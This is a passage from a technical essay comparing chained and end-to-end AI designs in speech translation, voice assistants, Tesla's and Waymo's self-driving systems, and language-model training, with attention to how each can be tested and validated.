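- On whole talks, two speech language models lost more than 90 per cent of their score. Voxtral and several chains lost almost nothing.
- On Mandarin dialects, chains using Whisper lost around 40 per cent relative to standard Mandarin, compared with 18 per cent for Voxtral.

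Papi and colleagues attribute differences between accents mainly to the speech encoder. The dialect figures suggest that the transcript matters too, because Whisper lost less than 5 per cent when it translated directly into English, without writing a Mandarin transcript for another model to translate. However, its translations of standard Mandarin may already have been poor, leaving less room for a drop.

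The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs an annual campaign in which research teams translate the same recordings. According to Papi and colleagues, chained systems with strong speech recognisers and language models outperformed direct systems in both 2024 and 2025. Scores from different years do not directly show whether the gap is closing, because the organisers keep making the main task harder with new languages, subjects and speaking styles (IWSLT, *Offline ST track*, 2026).

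Successive models from one developer give a better idea of the trend. On clips from YouTube, the older Qwen2-Audio scored 38.0 and Qwen3-Omni 66.3, while the best chain scored 66.2. The gap has therefore closed on that test, but the two Qwen models differ in more than size. Qwen3-Omni has a newer language model, and its developers included speech in pretraining, which Papi and colleagues suggest is important. The results are consistent with a crossover point, but no experiment here increased size alone. The scarcity of recordings paired with translations may also have delayed single models in catching up, since the recognisers and translators in a chain can each learn from large collections of their own.

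### Assistants that answer aloud

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's chain of three voice models with a single model, GPT-4o, in 2024. Both designs remain in use. *Conversation Coach* (2026) compares them in a system for rehearsing difficult conversations at work. One version used Amazon's end-to-end Nova Sonic 2, and the other chained Amazon Transcribe, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the synthesiser Amazon Polly. The median wait for the first sound of a reply was 1.4 seconds with the single model and 4.2 seconds with the chain. A language model judged that the chain kept to its assigned role better and sounded more authentic. The paper acknowledges that this advantage might come from Claude and not from the chained design.

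Companies also sell live translation as a finished service. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) tests Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Translate and a service from the company Gradium. Customers can only send audio to these products and receive the result, so they have to test them as black boxes, whatever their internal design.

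The delay in a chained voice assistant can come mainly from one slow component rather than from the chaining itself. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) timed each part of an assistant whose language model was trained to reason at length before answering. The language model caused more than 90 per cent of the delay that a user would notice and took about 60 times as long as the computation for synthesising speech, so removing the recogniser and the synthesiser would have saved very little time. Engineers can also shorten the delay by letting the language model start on a partial transcript while the user is still speaking. *LTS-VoiceAgent* (2026) takes this approach and tests it on speech full of hesitations and self-corrections, which can make the early reasoning useless. In Papi and colleagues' measurements, the slowest systems were Qwen3-Omni, which is a single model, and a chain that included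 a large language model, so model size mattered more than the number of models.

Chains have done better on tasks that call for exact instructions. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) tested how well assistants select software tools and fill in their settings from spoken requests. Chains consistently beat speech language models, especially at filling in the settings, although the speech models began answering sooner. Language model size does not seem to explain the difference, since the speech models had about 7 billion parameters and a chain with an 8-billion-parameter model filled in the settings about as well as one with 70 billion. The best speech model came close on simple requests in English. All these models are at least a year old, and newer speech models may have closed some of the gap.

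Billa compared speech language models with chains built on the same language model. The tests used synthetic voices for questions about news topics, sentiment and common sense, and the transcripts contained nearly everything needed to answer them. When other people talked in the background as loudly as the question, a strong Whisper chain lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. The direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common sense. On sentiment, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points ahead of the chain without the background talk and 5.6 points behind with it.

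This seems to contradict Papi and colleagues' finding that direct models cope better with noise. The difference in tasks probably matters more than the choice of systems, since both studies used Whisper chains and tested Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. A system can tell that a story is about football from a few keywords that survive the noise, but it needs nearly every word to translate the story, and a recogniser that invents a sentence ruins the translation. Buyers would have to test how well systems handle noise on their own task.

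Direct models have also been slow to show the expected advantage from hearing tone. On recognising emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, Billa's strong chain scored 51.8 per cent without any access to tone. The three direct models with published weights scored between 30 and 44 per cent, and Gemini scored 51.9. On sarcasm, Gemini used something the chain lacked and led by 68.1 per cent to 60.0. Billa found that Ultravox, one of the open models, kept information about pitch and loudness in its final layers but made little use of it, since removing it lowered accuracy on the two tasks by only 3 to 4 points. Translation between spoken languages has a similar problem. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system scored 1.2 points below humans on a five-point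 scale for conveying what speakers meant to do with their words.

### What engineers can do with a transcript

In a chained system, the transcript passed from the recogniser to the translator gives each component its own specification. Engineers score the recogniser by word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. They score the translator by giving it correct transcripts and rating its translations. If it translates those well but the recogniser's transcripts badly, the recogniser needs improvement.

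The word error rate treats all errors alike. If a speaker says "I can't come on Friday", the transcript "I can come on Friday" has one wrong word out of five, a rate of 20 per cent, and reverses the meaning. "I can't come Friday" has the same error rate, but its German translation would be the same as for the full sentence. Word error rate can therefore be only loosely connected to translation quality, as official results from IWSLT's 2026 campaign show. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) gives scores for two entries from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in a track where systems follow instructions to transcribe, translate or answer questions. One entry had a word error rate of 7.4 per cent and the other 17.0 per cent, but their scores for translation into German were 0.840 and 0.830.

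The other major benefit of a chain is that either part can be replaced. Papi and colleagues paired each of four recognisers with each of three language models, making 12 chains, so we can check how much changing one part affects what the other contributes. The table shows translation quality on YouTube clips and a gender gap measured on sentences about people in various occupations. The gap is the percentage by which accuracy for women falls short of accuracy for men, so a negative number means accuracy was higher for women.

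| Recogniser | Quality: Aya | Quality: Gemma 3 | Quality: Tower+ | Gap: Aya | Gap: Gemma 3 | Gap: Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 66.2 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 17.8 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 36.6 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 19.0 | 26.5 | −3.1 |
| Canary | 66.1 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 17.7 | 25.7 | −4.0 |
| OWSM | 53.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 18.9 | 25.2 | −4.2 |

Quality on these clips depends almost entirely on the recogniser, and the gender gap almost entirely on the language model. A team with a SeamlessM4T and Gemma 3 chain could fix the quality problem by replacing SeamlessM4T with Whisper and the gender gap by replacing Gemma 3 with Tower+, and could predict both results from tests of other combinations. The parts are separable enough for engineering purposes, at least on these two measures.

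The same reasoning does not hold for speech language models. Voxtral, DeSTA2 and Qwen2-Audio all use Whisper's encoder, but Qwen2-Audio performs much worse on stuttered speech, so an engineer cannot predict how a system will behave from its encoder alone. Billa also found that systems with similar-looking parts can divide the work differently. A simple decoder could recover about half of the spoken characters from the input to Qwen2-Audio's language model, but only 3 per cent from the input to Ultravox's, rising to 20 per cent by the last layer. Qwen2-Audio's encoder seems to do much of the recognition, while Ultravox appears to spread it through the language model. The decoder could detect only information in a simple linear form, so Ultravox's language model may have received more text than the decoder found.

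Engineers can also use the transcript to find faults. Ultravox and a Whisper chain with the same language model often failed on the same news stories, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96 per cent of the time. In 81 per cent of those shared failures, the transcript was correct. A better recogniser would not have helped in those cases, because the language model misclassified the stories. For example, it put one about Cisco and Microsoft under business instead of technology. In another case, both systems misheard "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto. Engineers could see the cause in the chain's transcript, but Billa had to infer it for the direct model by comparing the two systems.

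### A direct model that also writes a transcript

A single model could in principle use all the information in the audio and also produce a readable transcript. Many speech language models can already transcribe when asked, so an assistant could display a transcript next to its answer, and engineers could measure the transcript's word error rate as before. But that would test only how well the model transcribes. The model might derive its answer from the audio without using the transcript, just as a driving network can report the lane correctly but steer using other information.

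A model's translation can improve while its transcription gets slightly worse. *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track* (2026) describes a single model that transcribes, translates and answers questions. In the official IWSLT results, it translated better than the laboratory's best model from the year before in every language tested, but its word error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher. An engineer who judged the translations by the transcripts would have wrongly concluded that the new model was slightly worse at translation.

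Billa looked for a transcript inside the models rather than in their written output. Billa used Ultravox's own output vocabulary to convert its last layer into text, and about a third of the words matched the true transcript. Billa then gave this text to a separate copy of the same language model. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly. On sentiment, it scored 51.3 per cent, about as good as guessing, while Ultravox scored 84.2 per cent. Ultravox must have used information missing from the recovered text, so that text would be an incomplete record of what led to the answer.

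In another test, Billa removed the directions in the models' internal vectors that best predicted the first spoken word. Accuracy fell almost to zero on every task, and Billa concluded that the models need an internal representation of the text. The result supports a weaker claim, because the removal continued while the models wrote their replies and may have disrupted their writing as well as their access to the spoken words. Guessing on a question with two possible answers gives about 50 per cent accuracy, so scores near zero mean that the models had stopped producing usable answers.

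If a model writes a transcript before its answer, engineers can test more directly whether the answer depends on the transcript. They can keep the recording of "I can't come on Friday", change the transcript to "I can come on Friday", and let the model continue from there. If the German translation changes to match, it depends on the transcript in that case. If it still means the guest can't come, the model is relying on the audio. They would need to repeat this with many recordings, especially noisy ones, because a model might follow the transcript when the audio is poor and ignore it when the audio is clear.

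Training can encourage a speech model to use text as an intermediate step. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) found that speech language models reasoned as well in written steps as in spoken ones, and that the written steps took half as many tokens (the units a model reads and writes), so a readable stage need not reduce performance. But to guarantee that the answer depends on the transcript, engineers would have to cut off the model's access to the audio once it has written the transcript. The system would then have the same interface as a chain, and the guest's pause and irritation would no longer reach the part that translates.

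## Self-driving cars: Tesla and Waymo

Speech engineers can still choose between a chain of models and a single model, but in self-driving cars the two designs have partly merged. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and Tesla both now use end-to-end training for the networks that drive their cars. They disagree about what should stay readable inside the system and whether a separate component should check the system's decisions.

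### The older stack and its tests

Tesla and Waymo both started with a chain of stages, which engineers call a stack. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) supply the data, and the four stages use it to move the car.

| Stage | What it passes on | What engineers test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Objects with their positions and sizes, lanes, signs and traffic lights | Whether it finds every labelled object in a recording and puts it in the right place |
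| Prediction | Likely paths of other road users over the next few seconds | How far the predicted paths lie from the ones people actually took |
| Planning | A trajectory for the car | Whether the trajectory avoids collisions and obeys traffic rules in recorded or simulated scenes |
| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | How closely the car follows the trajectory and whether it stays stable |

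Engineers score perception by comparing the box the system draws around an object with the true box. They divide the volume the two boxes share by the total volume they cover together, and for cars they often require at least 0.7. A box of the right size around a car 4 metres long fails if it is more than about 70 centimetres too far forward.

Fixed interfaces between the stages let engineers check and update one part at a time, but they can also omit information that later stages need. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) compares a motorway beside a traffic jam with a street where a school has just let out and a bus is waiting. Perception correctly marks the road ahead as free space in both scenes, although a child is likely to run into the road only on the school street.

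They also point out that the stages increasingly depend on each other. Suppose a car is about to merge in front of a van. The prediction stage forecasts that the van will slow down because the car is merging, and the planner merges because of that forecast. Every value passed between the stages is permissible, but the van may not slow down. Testing one stage at a time is poorly suited to finding this circular reasoning.

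### When a better part makes a worse system

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which improving one part of a system made the whole system worse, even after the researchers retrained everything that depended on that part. This is a counterexample to the assumption, also made by engineers who rely on component tests, that improving a part improves the system.

Their system finds cars and pedestrians with two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. This shift, called the disparity, gives the object's depth, which equals a constant *C* divided by the disparity. One network estimates the disparity, a fixed formula converts it into points in space, and separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians among the points. Wu and colleagues replaced the disparity network with a more accurate one, which reduced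 the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors. The car detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, fell from 39.91 to 38.75. With another type of detector, it fell from 33.64 to 32.78.

The new network was more accurate for points within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that, where the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2. Most cars in the recordings were far away, where small errors in disparity matter much more. If *C* is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an extra error of 0.1 pixels shifts its estimated position by 2.5 centimetres. At 40 metres, the disparity is 10 pixels and the same error shifts the estimated position by 40 centimetres, more than half the error allowed for a box to count as correct.

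Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity network was better, yet one detector's score dropped from 34.42 to 27.64. Its training examples included pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues think the noisier distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, the new network raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20, close to the original system's 34.42.

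Parts can also depend on each other's mistakes. A car might divide an estimated distance by an estimated speed to predict when it will reach an obstacle. If both estimates are too high by the same percentage, the predicted time is still correct. If an engineer then corrects only the speed, the predicted time becomes too long and the car brakes late. Retraining the planner would correct for a constant error in the distance, but not for one that varies from day to day, because the planner's inputs don't include the current error.

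In the Mobileye researchers' argument for training through components, these failures fall under the residual term, which is the chance that a system fails even though every part works. But having separate parts also made the failures easy to explain. Wu and colleagues could give the car detector the true disparities, which raised its score from 39.91 to 68.06 and showed how much accurate depth improves detection. They could then compare errors at different distances. If the system had been a black box, they would have seen only that the new version found fewer cars.

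End-to-end training would address the cause of the car detector's problem, because the detector's error signal would train the disparity network to reduce the mistakes that affect detection. This might not fully solve the problem, because a car detector and a pedestrian detector can produce conflicting updates to the network they share. Joint training is also impractical when different companies own the parts, or when gradients cannot pass through one of them.

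### Tesla's case for a single network

Tesla used to build its driving software from explicit modules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, acknowledges that this made debugging much easier. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) explained that the company moved to one large network because its engineers could not write down what people want from a driver. For example, braking early for an obstacle makes the ride smoother, but braking too early makes it slow, and the right moment depends on speed and situation.

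Elluswamy's favourite example is a large puddle on a two-way road. A car should not normally enter the oncoming lane, but driving round the puddle is sensible when the road is visibly clear for a long way ahead. An engineer who writes the planner as a sum of costs has to decide how bad driving through a puddle is compared with risking a head-on collision, and then make similar decisions for thousands of other situations. A network trained on human driving learns these trade-offs from examples. Elluswamy also showed one car waiting for the last chicken in a group to cross, and another backing away from geese that had settled on the road and then driving round them.

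This is a good argument against hand-written rules, but it does not show that perception and planning must be trained together. Engineers could give a learned planner a readable list that includes a puddle and an empty oncoming lane, and the planner could learn from human drivers when to go round the puddle. The chickens are a harder case, because engineers would have had to include the chickens' intentions in the list.

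Elluswamy's complaint about the interface is more relevant to joint training. He says the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined and loses critical information, including how uncertain perception was. Suppose the cameras pick up a shape between two parked cars that has a 30 per cent chance of being a child. If perception passes on only objects with a probability above 50 per cent, the planner receives nothing and the car keeps its speed, although a 30 per cent chance of a child is ample reason to slow down. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) accepts that engineers can technically pass probabilities across the interface instead, but doubts that this works well in practice.

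He gave another reason in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The layers that process images therefore get the feedback that the disparity network lacked. A single network also reaches a decision in a predictable time, whereas the running time of branching code varies with the scene.

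Elluswamy estimates that thirty seconds of video and other data come to about 2 billion tokens, which the network must reduce to two, the next steering and acceleration commands. With so many inputs, the network can easily learn to respond to a false cause, for example by braking because tree branches are shaking. To counter this, Tesla collects data on unusual situations from its customers' cars and trains the network on it.

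He also expects a large enough model to escape the cycle in which fixing one problem creates another. But Tesla still has to retest the whole network after each retraining. It does this partly with a simulator, a second network that generates video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Engineers replayed an incident in which a car had passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and confirmed that newer software left more room. They can also make another vehicle cut in front of the car while keeping the rest of the scene the same. The simulator learns from the same data as the driving network, which keeps training costs low but may also leave both networks with the same gaps.

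Tesla has a strong commercial interest in this account. It sells the cars and the software, and Elluswamy urged his audience in 2026 to buy one of the cars. Tesla said then that it had shipped the software to 1.3 million vehicles, so a method that benefits from a large fleet's data suits it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Tesla and the British company Wayve may play down the modularity of their systems because investors like the idea of a radical break with Waymo.

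### What Tesla reads out of its network

Tesla's engineers debug the network by examining other outputs as well as its steering commands. They can prompt it to identify vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and the occupied space around the car, and can ask it in plain language why it made a decision. Another output is a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, built from many small fuzzy blobs using a technique called Gaussian splatting. Engineers can rotate the reconstruction to check, for example, whether the network correctly estimated the gap beside a parked car.

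In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy compared these outputs to reasoning traces. If the car does the wrong thing, engineers can look for where its understanding failed, and he said this is how Tesla can make guarantees about rare situations. Most of these outputs don't support that claim. In his 2025 talk, he called everything except the control actions auxiliary. As with a separate lane output, the network can correctly output that cones block the road and still compute its path from other information.

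Training a network to recognise cones may well improve the layers it also uses for steering. If the car makes a bad turn and an engineer finds that the network missed the cones, that is a plausible explanation for the turn.

Text that the network generates before it acts could be better evidence of how it decides. Elluswamy said that the model can reason at greater length when a situation calls for it and then produce an action consistent with the reasoning. Engineers could edit the text to test whether the action changes with it, as with a speech model's transcript. But long reasoning takes too much time to use for every decision, and the decisions that most need explaining may be those the car makes in a fraction of a second.

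### Waymo's readable objects beside opaque vectors

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, describes a model with a few large parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and lets the car react quickly. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini, handles scenes that require general knowledge. For instance, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, it can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even though there may be room to drive past. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

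The parts of Waymo's system exchange learned vectors that people cannot read, and during training the error signal travels back through every part. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout in readable form. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end". Waymo uses vectors for a reason similar to Elluswamy's. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

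Researchers had already built networks that kept perception, prediction and planning as recognisable stages but trained them under a shared objective. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, name MP3, UniAD and DiffStack as examples. They argue that this design makes an end-to-end network easier to interpret while keeping the benefits of joint learning.

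Because the objects are readable, engineers can test the encoder against its own specification by checking whether it finds everything in a scene whose contents they know. But the decoder also receives the vectors, so a perfect list of objects does not guarantee that the decoder plans around them. Tesla's system has the same limitation, but in Waymo's, other parts of the system also use the list. They use it for safety checks in the car, as the basis for simulated worlds, and as feedback for the Critic, a model that searches driving records for poor behaviour. A mistake in the list can therefore matter even when it doesn't affect the decoder's plan, which makes testing the list more valuable.

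The parts are less separable than they look in a diagram. As in the braking example, an engineer who replaced the encoder would probably have to retrain the decoder too, even if the new encoder produced a better list. The car also runs smaller models that Waymo trains to imitate the large ones. These have a similar structure, but engineers still have to test them separately.

In August 2026, Waymo took a firmer line, rejecting both highly modular and pure end-to-end systems in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Its specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, had become "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale, so the company moved to fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant. Waymo also warns that a pure end-to-end network, which turns pixels directly into steering commands, can fail in ways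 that are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems "are not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*).

Neither the post nor the interview gives measurements for the pure systems that Waymo tried. As Axios points out, the standards that Waymo wants regulators and rivals to adopt also favour a company with 15 years of testing behind it. Waymo's abandonment of specialised modules is more persuasive, because it goes against the company's own argument. Waymo most wants to be able to validate its system, but it has still given up much of the division of labour that its engineers originally designed.

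### What a separate checker can establish

Waymo's cars also have a validation layer that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo describes the layer as a separate, AI-based system that compares the trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Such a checker has most of the engineering affordances that Drexler feared losing. Its function is identifiable, and engineers can test it without the driving model. They can give it millions of trajectories, including some that pass through a pedestrian or a wall, and count how many of the unsafe ones it accepts. The results still hold after Waymo retrains the driving model, unless the new model produces kinds of trajectory that the tests left out. Engineers can work out the right answer in advance for checks based on physics, but less so for the methods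 inspired by generative AI that Waymo says the layer also uses.

But the checker needs accurate information about the road. Suppose the car proposes to continue at 15 metres per second, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 30 metres ahead. The checker can calculate that the car would reach her in two seconds, and reject the plan. If its information places her three metres too far to the left, or omits her, it would approve the same plan. Waymo has not said in either post whether the checker does its own perception. According to the December post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the checker depends heavily on those signals, the decoder and the checker could both miss a pedestrian whom the encoder missed, and multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate how often they fail together.

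A wider problem in Waymo's design is that the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driving model would risk "grading its own homework", but the Critic may have inherited some of the driving model's blind spots. Tesla has a simpler version of the problem. Each of its cars has two computers that run copies of the same networks and cross-check each other. This guards against a broken chip or a lost power supply, but if one copy fails to recognise a pedestrian, the other will usually fail as well.

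A checker that rejects too many trajectories is also useless. If a car proposes ten trajectories a second and the checker wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it will interrupt the drive about every 17 minutes, assuming its errors don't cluster. To interrupt only once in 1,000 hours, it can wrongly reject no more than one trajectory in 36 million. When the checker does reject a trajectory, the car needs a safe alternative, and stopping abruptly may not be safe on a fast road.

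A strict ban on entering the oncoming lane would also leave Elluswamy's car waiting behind the puddle. Engineers could relax the rule for clear roads, but each exception moves more of the judgement into the checker and makes its specification harder to write. The checker is best at blocking clearly dangerous trajectories. It does not show that the driving model chose well among the permitted ones, or slowed down outside the school before any child appeared.

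### A backup that hid the planner's failure

An experiment on a real car shows how a working safeguard can hide a broken component. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues added a readable stage called CW-Net to a test vehicle's planner. MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, collaborated on the work, which *Nature* published in September 2026.

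CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner and converts the planner's internal vectors into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". Unlike Tesla's auxiliary outputs, these scores feed into the final layers, which have to use them to choose a trajectory. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, and also trained it to reproduce the original planner's driving. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the researchers, reports that driving ability differed by less than 1 per cent in benchmark comparisons with leading driving algorithms.

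In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Although the concept did not match the road, it correctly showed why the car had stopped, which an engineer needs to know to fix the problem.

In another test the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but CW-Net showed that the planner was not accounting for the cyclist. MIT News reports that the planner's chosen trajectory would have caused a collision. The car stopped because a backup system braked when it got too close, though anyone watching from outside would have recorded a success. After seeing the display, the safety driver became more cautious near the cyclist, and later analysis confirmed that the caution was justified.

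The backup worked as intended, but a team that counted the stops as evidence that the planner worked would have believed it had two working safeguards when it had one. Engineers can avoid this mistake by recording every intervention by the backup and checking what the planner would have done without it. They need the planner's proposed trajectory for this, but they don't need to understand the planner's internals. CW-Net adds an explanation of why the proposal was bad.

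The planner was an experimental version with known gaps, so the test does not show how often planners in commercial service fail in this way. Even when decisions are forced through named concepts, a concept's score may reflect more than its name describes. For example, a high score for "close to cyclist" might also reflect a narrow road. The concepts did help people anticipate what the car would do, both on the test track and in larger online studies, where non-experts watched simulations of real situations from Las Vegas.

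### How people test these systems

Few testers of end-to-end systems have tools of this kind. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 people who test or study automated driving, including 20 who worked on end-to-end systems. Of those 20, 13 used black-box tests and 10 used grey-box tests, which use partial access to the system, for instance to check the activity of intermediate layers or estimate which inputs influenced a decision. None reported white-box testing, which requires full access to the internal workings.

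These percentages represent 13, 10 and 0 people, and participants could choose more than one answer. If 14 per cent of all such testers used white-box tests, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and e-mail addresses on GitHub, and 15 of the 20 worked at research institutes. The result is therefore weak evidence about what Tesla or Waymo does internally.

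The same survey shows that testers of conventional stacks also use black-box testing. Among those who tested individual modules, 60 per cent used it, as did 90 per cent of those who tested a complete stack. In a conventional stack, testers can treat a single module as the black box. They can give a perception module a street scene and check its list of objects without seeing inside it, because the module has a specification. In an undivided network, the only output with an obvious specification is the driving.

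Opinions about which design is simpler depended on people's jobs. Researchers and algorithm developers tended to find end-to-end systems simpler because there are fewer interfaces to manage. People concerned with deployment said these systems can be more complex in practice because opaque networks are harder to debug, validate and check against regulations.

### What the safety records can and cannot show

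Both companies say their cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo claimed in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, after well over 100 million miles with nobody driving. By August 2026 it had passed 200 million miles. In June 2026 Elluswamy said that, over more than 10 billion miles, people driving with Tesla's software were twice as safe as people driving manually with its active safety features on. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show which design is safer, because Waymo's are for cars with nobody driving and Tesla's are for people driving with its software.

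The comparisons use different baselines. Tesla's is a driver in a modern car that already intervenes to prevent some crashes, while Waymo's is human drivers in general. Most of Tesla's miles also come from customers who have to supervise the software, so its record measures the software and an attentive person together. Drivers may also be quicker to take over in difficult conditions, in which case some of the most dangerous miles would count as manual driving. As of June 2026, Tesla runs robotaxis without supervision only in Austin, Houston and Dallas.

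The cars also have different sensors and maps. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar and prepares detailed maps before it opens a service, whereas Tesla relies on cameras and ordinary navigation data. A lidar that detects a pedestrian in the dark improves the safety record whether engineers trained the network behind it jointly or in stages. Waymo also chooses where it operates, while Tesla's customers take their cars almost anywhere. One of Elluswamy's videos shows a Tesla on a Chinese mountain road so narrow that the car had to reverse a long way to let another pass.

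Each company's record also combines results from many versions of its system, because both companies keep retraining their networks. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a new version every ten weeks, so that each version covers 40 million miles. Even if a version causes no serious crash in that distance, engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its serious-crash rate is below about one in 13 million miles. To use evidence from earlier versions, they need reasons to think that the new one has not become worse in some respect. Tests of an unchanged checker can supply some of those reasons.

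Both companies train their driving networks end to end, so even a perfect comparison between them would not show how end-to-end training compares with the older stack. To isolate the effect of architecture, a company would have to compare systems that use the same sensors and training data and drive on the same streets. Waymo could provide some of the evidence without building anything new, by publishing how often its validation layer blocks a trajectory and how many of the blocked trajectories would have ended in a collision.

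## General-purpose language models: many tasks in one network

A driving network performs one task, however complicated. Drexler asked about the inputs, internal architecture, outputs and objectives of a system that would perform nearly every task. Language models come closest to this so far, and their developers have settled on much the same answers to his questions.

### Four answers to Drexler's question

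The input is a sequence of tokens. A tokeniser cuts text into words and pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each. Images can join the same sequence. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) cut each picture into 256 square patches and used a single layer of weights to turn each patch into a vector the same length as a text token's. DeepMind had already trained one transformer, Gato, in 2022 to play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm by converting the data for all of these tasks into tokens.

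The architecture is a single transformer. In each layer, the vector for each token takes in information from other tokens and then passes through further weights. A contract, a recipe and a computer program all go through the same layers. Many recent models split some layers into "experts", but their developers don't assign subjects to the experts.

The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It can also operate other software this way. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, trains its models to write requests to outside tools in a fixed XML format, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Engineers can read and block those requests, so this interface keeps one of the controls that Drexler proposed.

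The model is first trained to predict the next token. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Suppose a web page explains that the French word for cheese is "fromage". Raising the probability of "fromage" from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the loss on that token from 2.3 to 0.7. The same improvement on a closing bracket in a program, or on the answer to a sum, cuts the loss just as much. Developers therefore don't need separate scores for translation, programming and arithmetic. The drawback is that each task counts in proportion to the number of tokens it takes up, however important it is.

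Pretraining of this kind produces a model that continues documents. To make it useful, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for results such as a program that passes its tests.

### Why the process is not strictly end to end

In each of these stages, training adjusts the whole network using a signal computed from its output. But no error signal passes from one stage back to the previous one, and people choose the data and objective for each stage.

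*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the training stages of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, some of them written by R1-Zero, and applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems. Next it returned to the original pretrained network and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A last round of reinforcement learning used varied prompts and included safety training. Because DeepSeek had restarted from the pretrained network, anything the earlier stages taught could reach the final model only through these examples. People can read the examples and remove bad ones, much as engineers can check a transcript before it reaches a translator, but only during development.

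DeepSeek has also trained one internal component on its own objective. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an "indexer" that scores the earlier tokens in a long text and selects 2,048 of them for the main network to use. DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to predict where the main network's attention would fall. Later it trained both together, but blocked the main network's error signal from reaching the indexer. Engineers can say what the indexer does and measure how well it works. But it selects relevant tokens on any subject, which is not a task a user would name.

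The main network has also taken over the work of other components. Chatbots typically use a separate small model to decide whether a question needs a web search, write the search query and give the conversation a title. In DeepSeek's V4 models, special tokens at the end of the input make the main network do these jobs. This avoids processing the conversation twice and leaves one fewer model to maintain, but engineers can no longer replace the part that does these jobs without changing the main network. V4 also doesn't use conventional reward models, which grade answers that no simple test can check. The network that writes the answers now grades them too, so it may miss its own errors.

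### How broad one network has become

DeepSeek tested its pretrained networks before any fine-tuning, and the results show how much next-token prediction achieves by itself. The table gives scores out of 100 for three successive networks.

| What the test covers | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (Simple-QA Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| Academic and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
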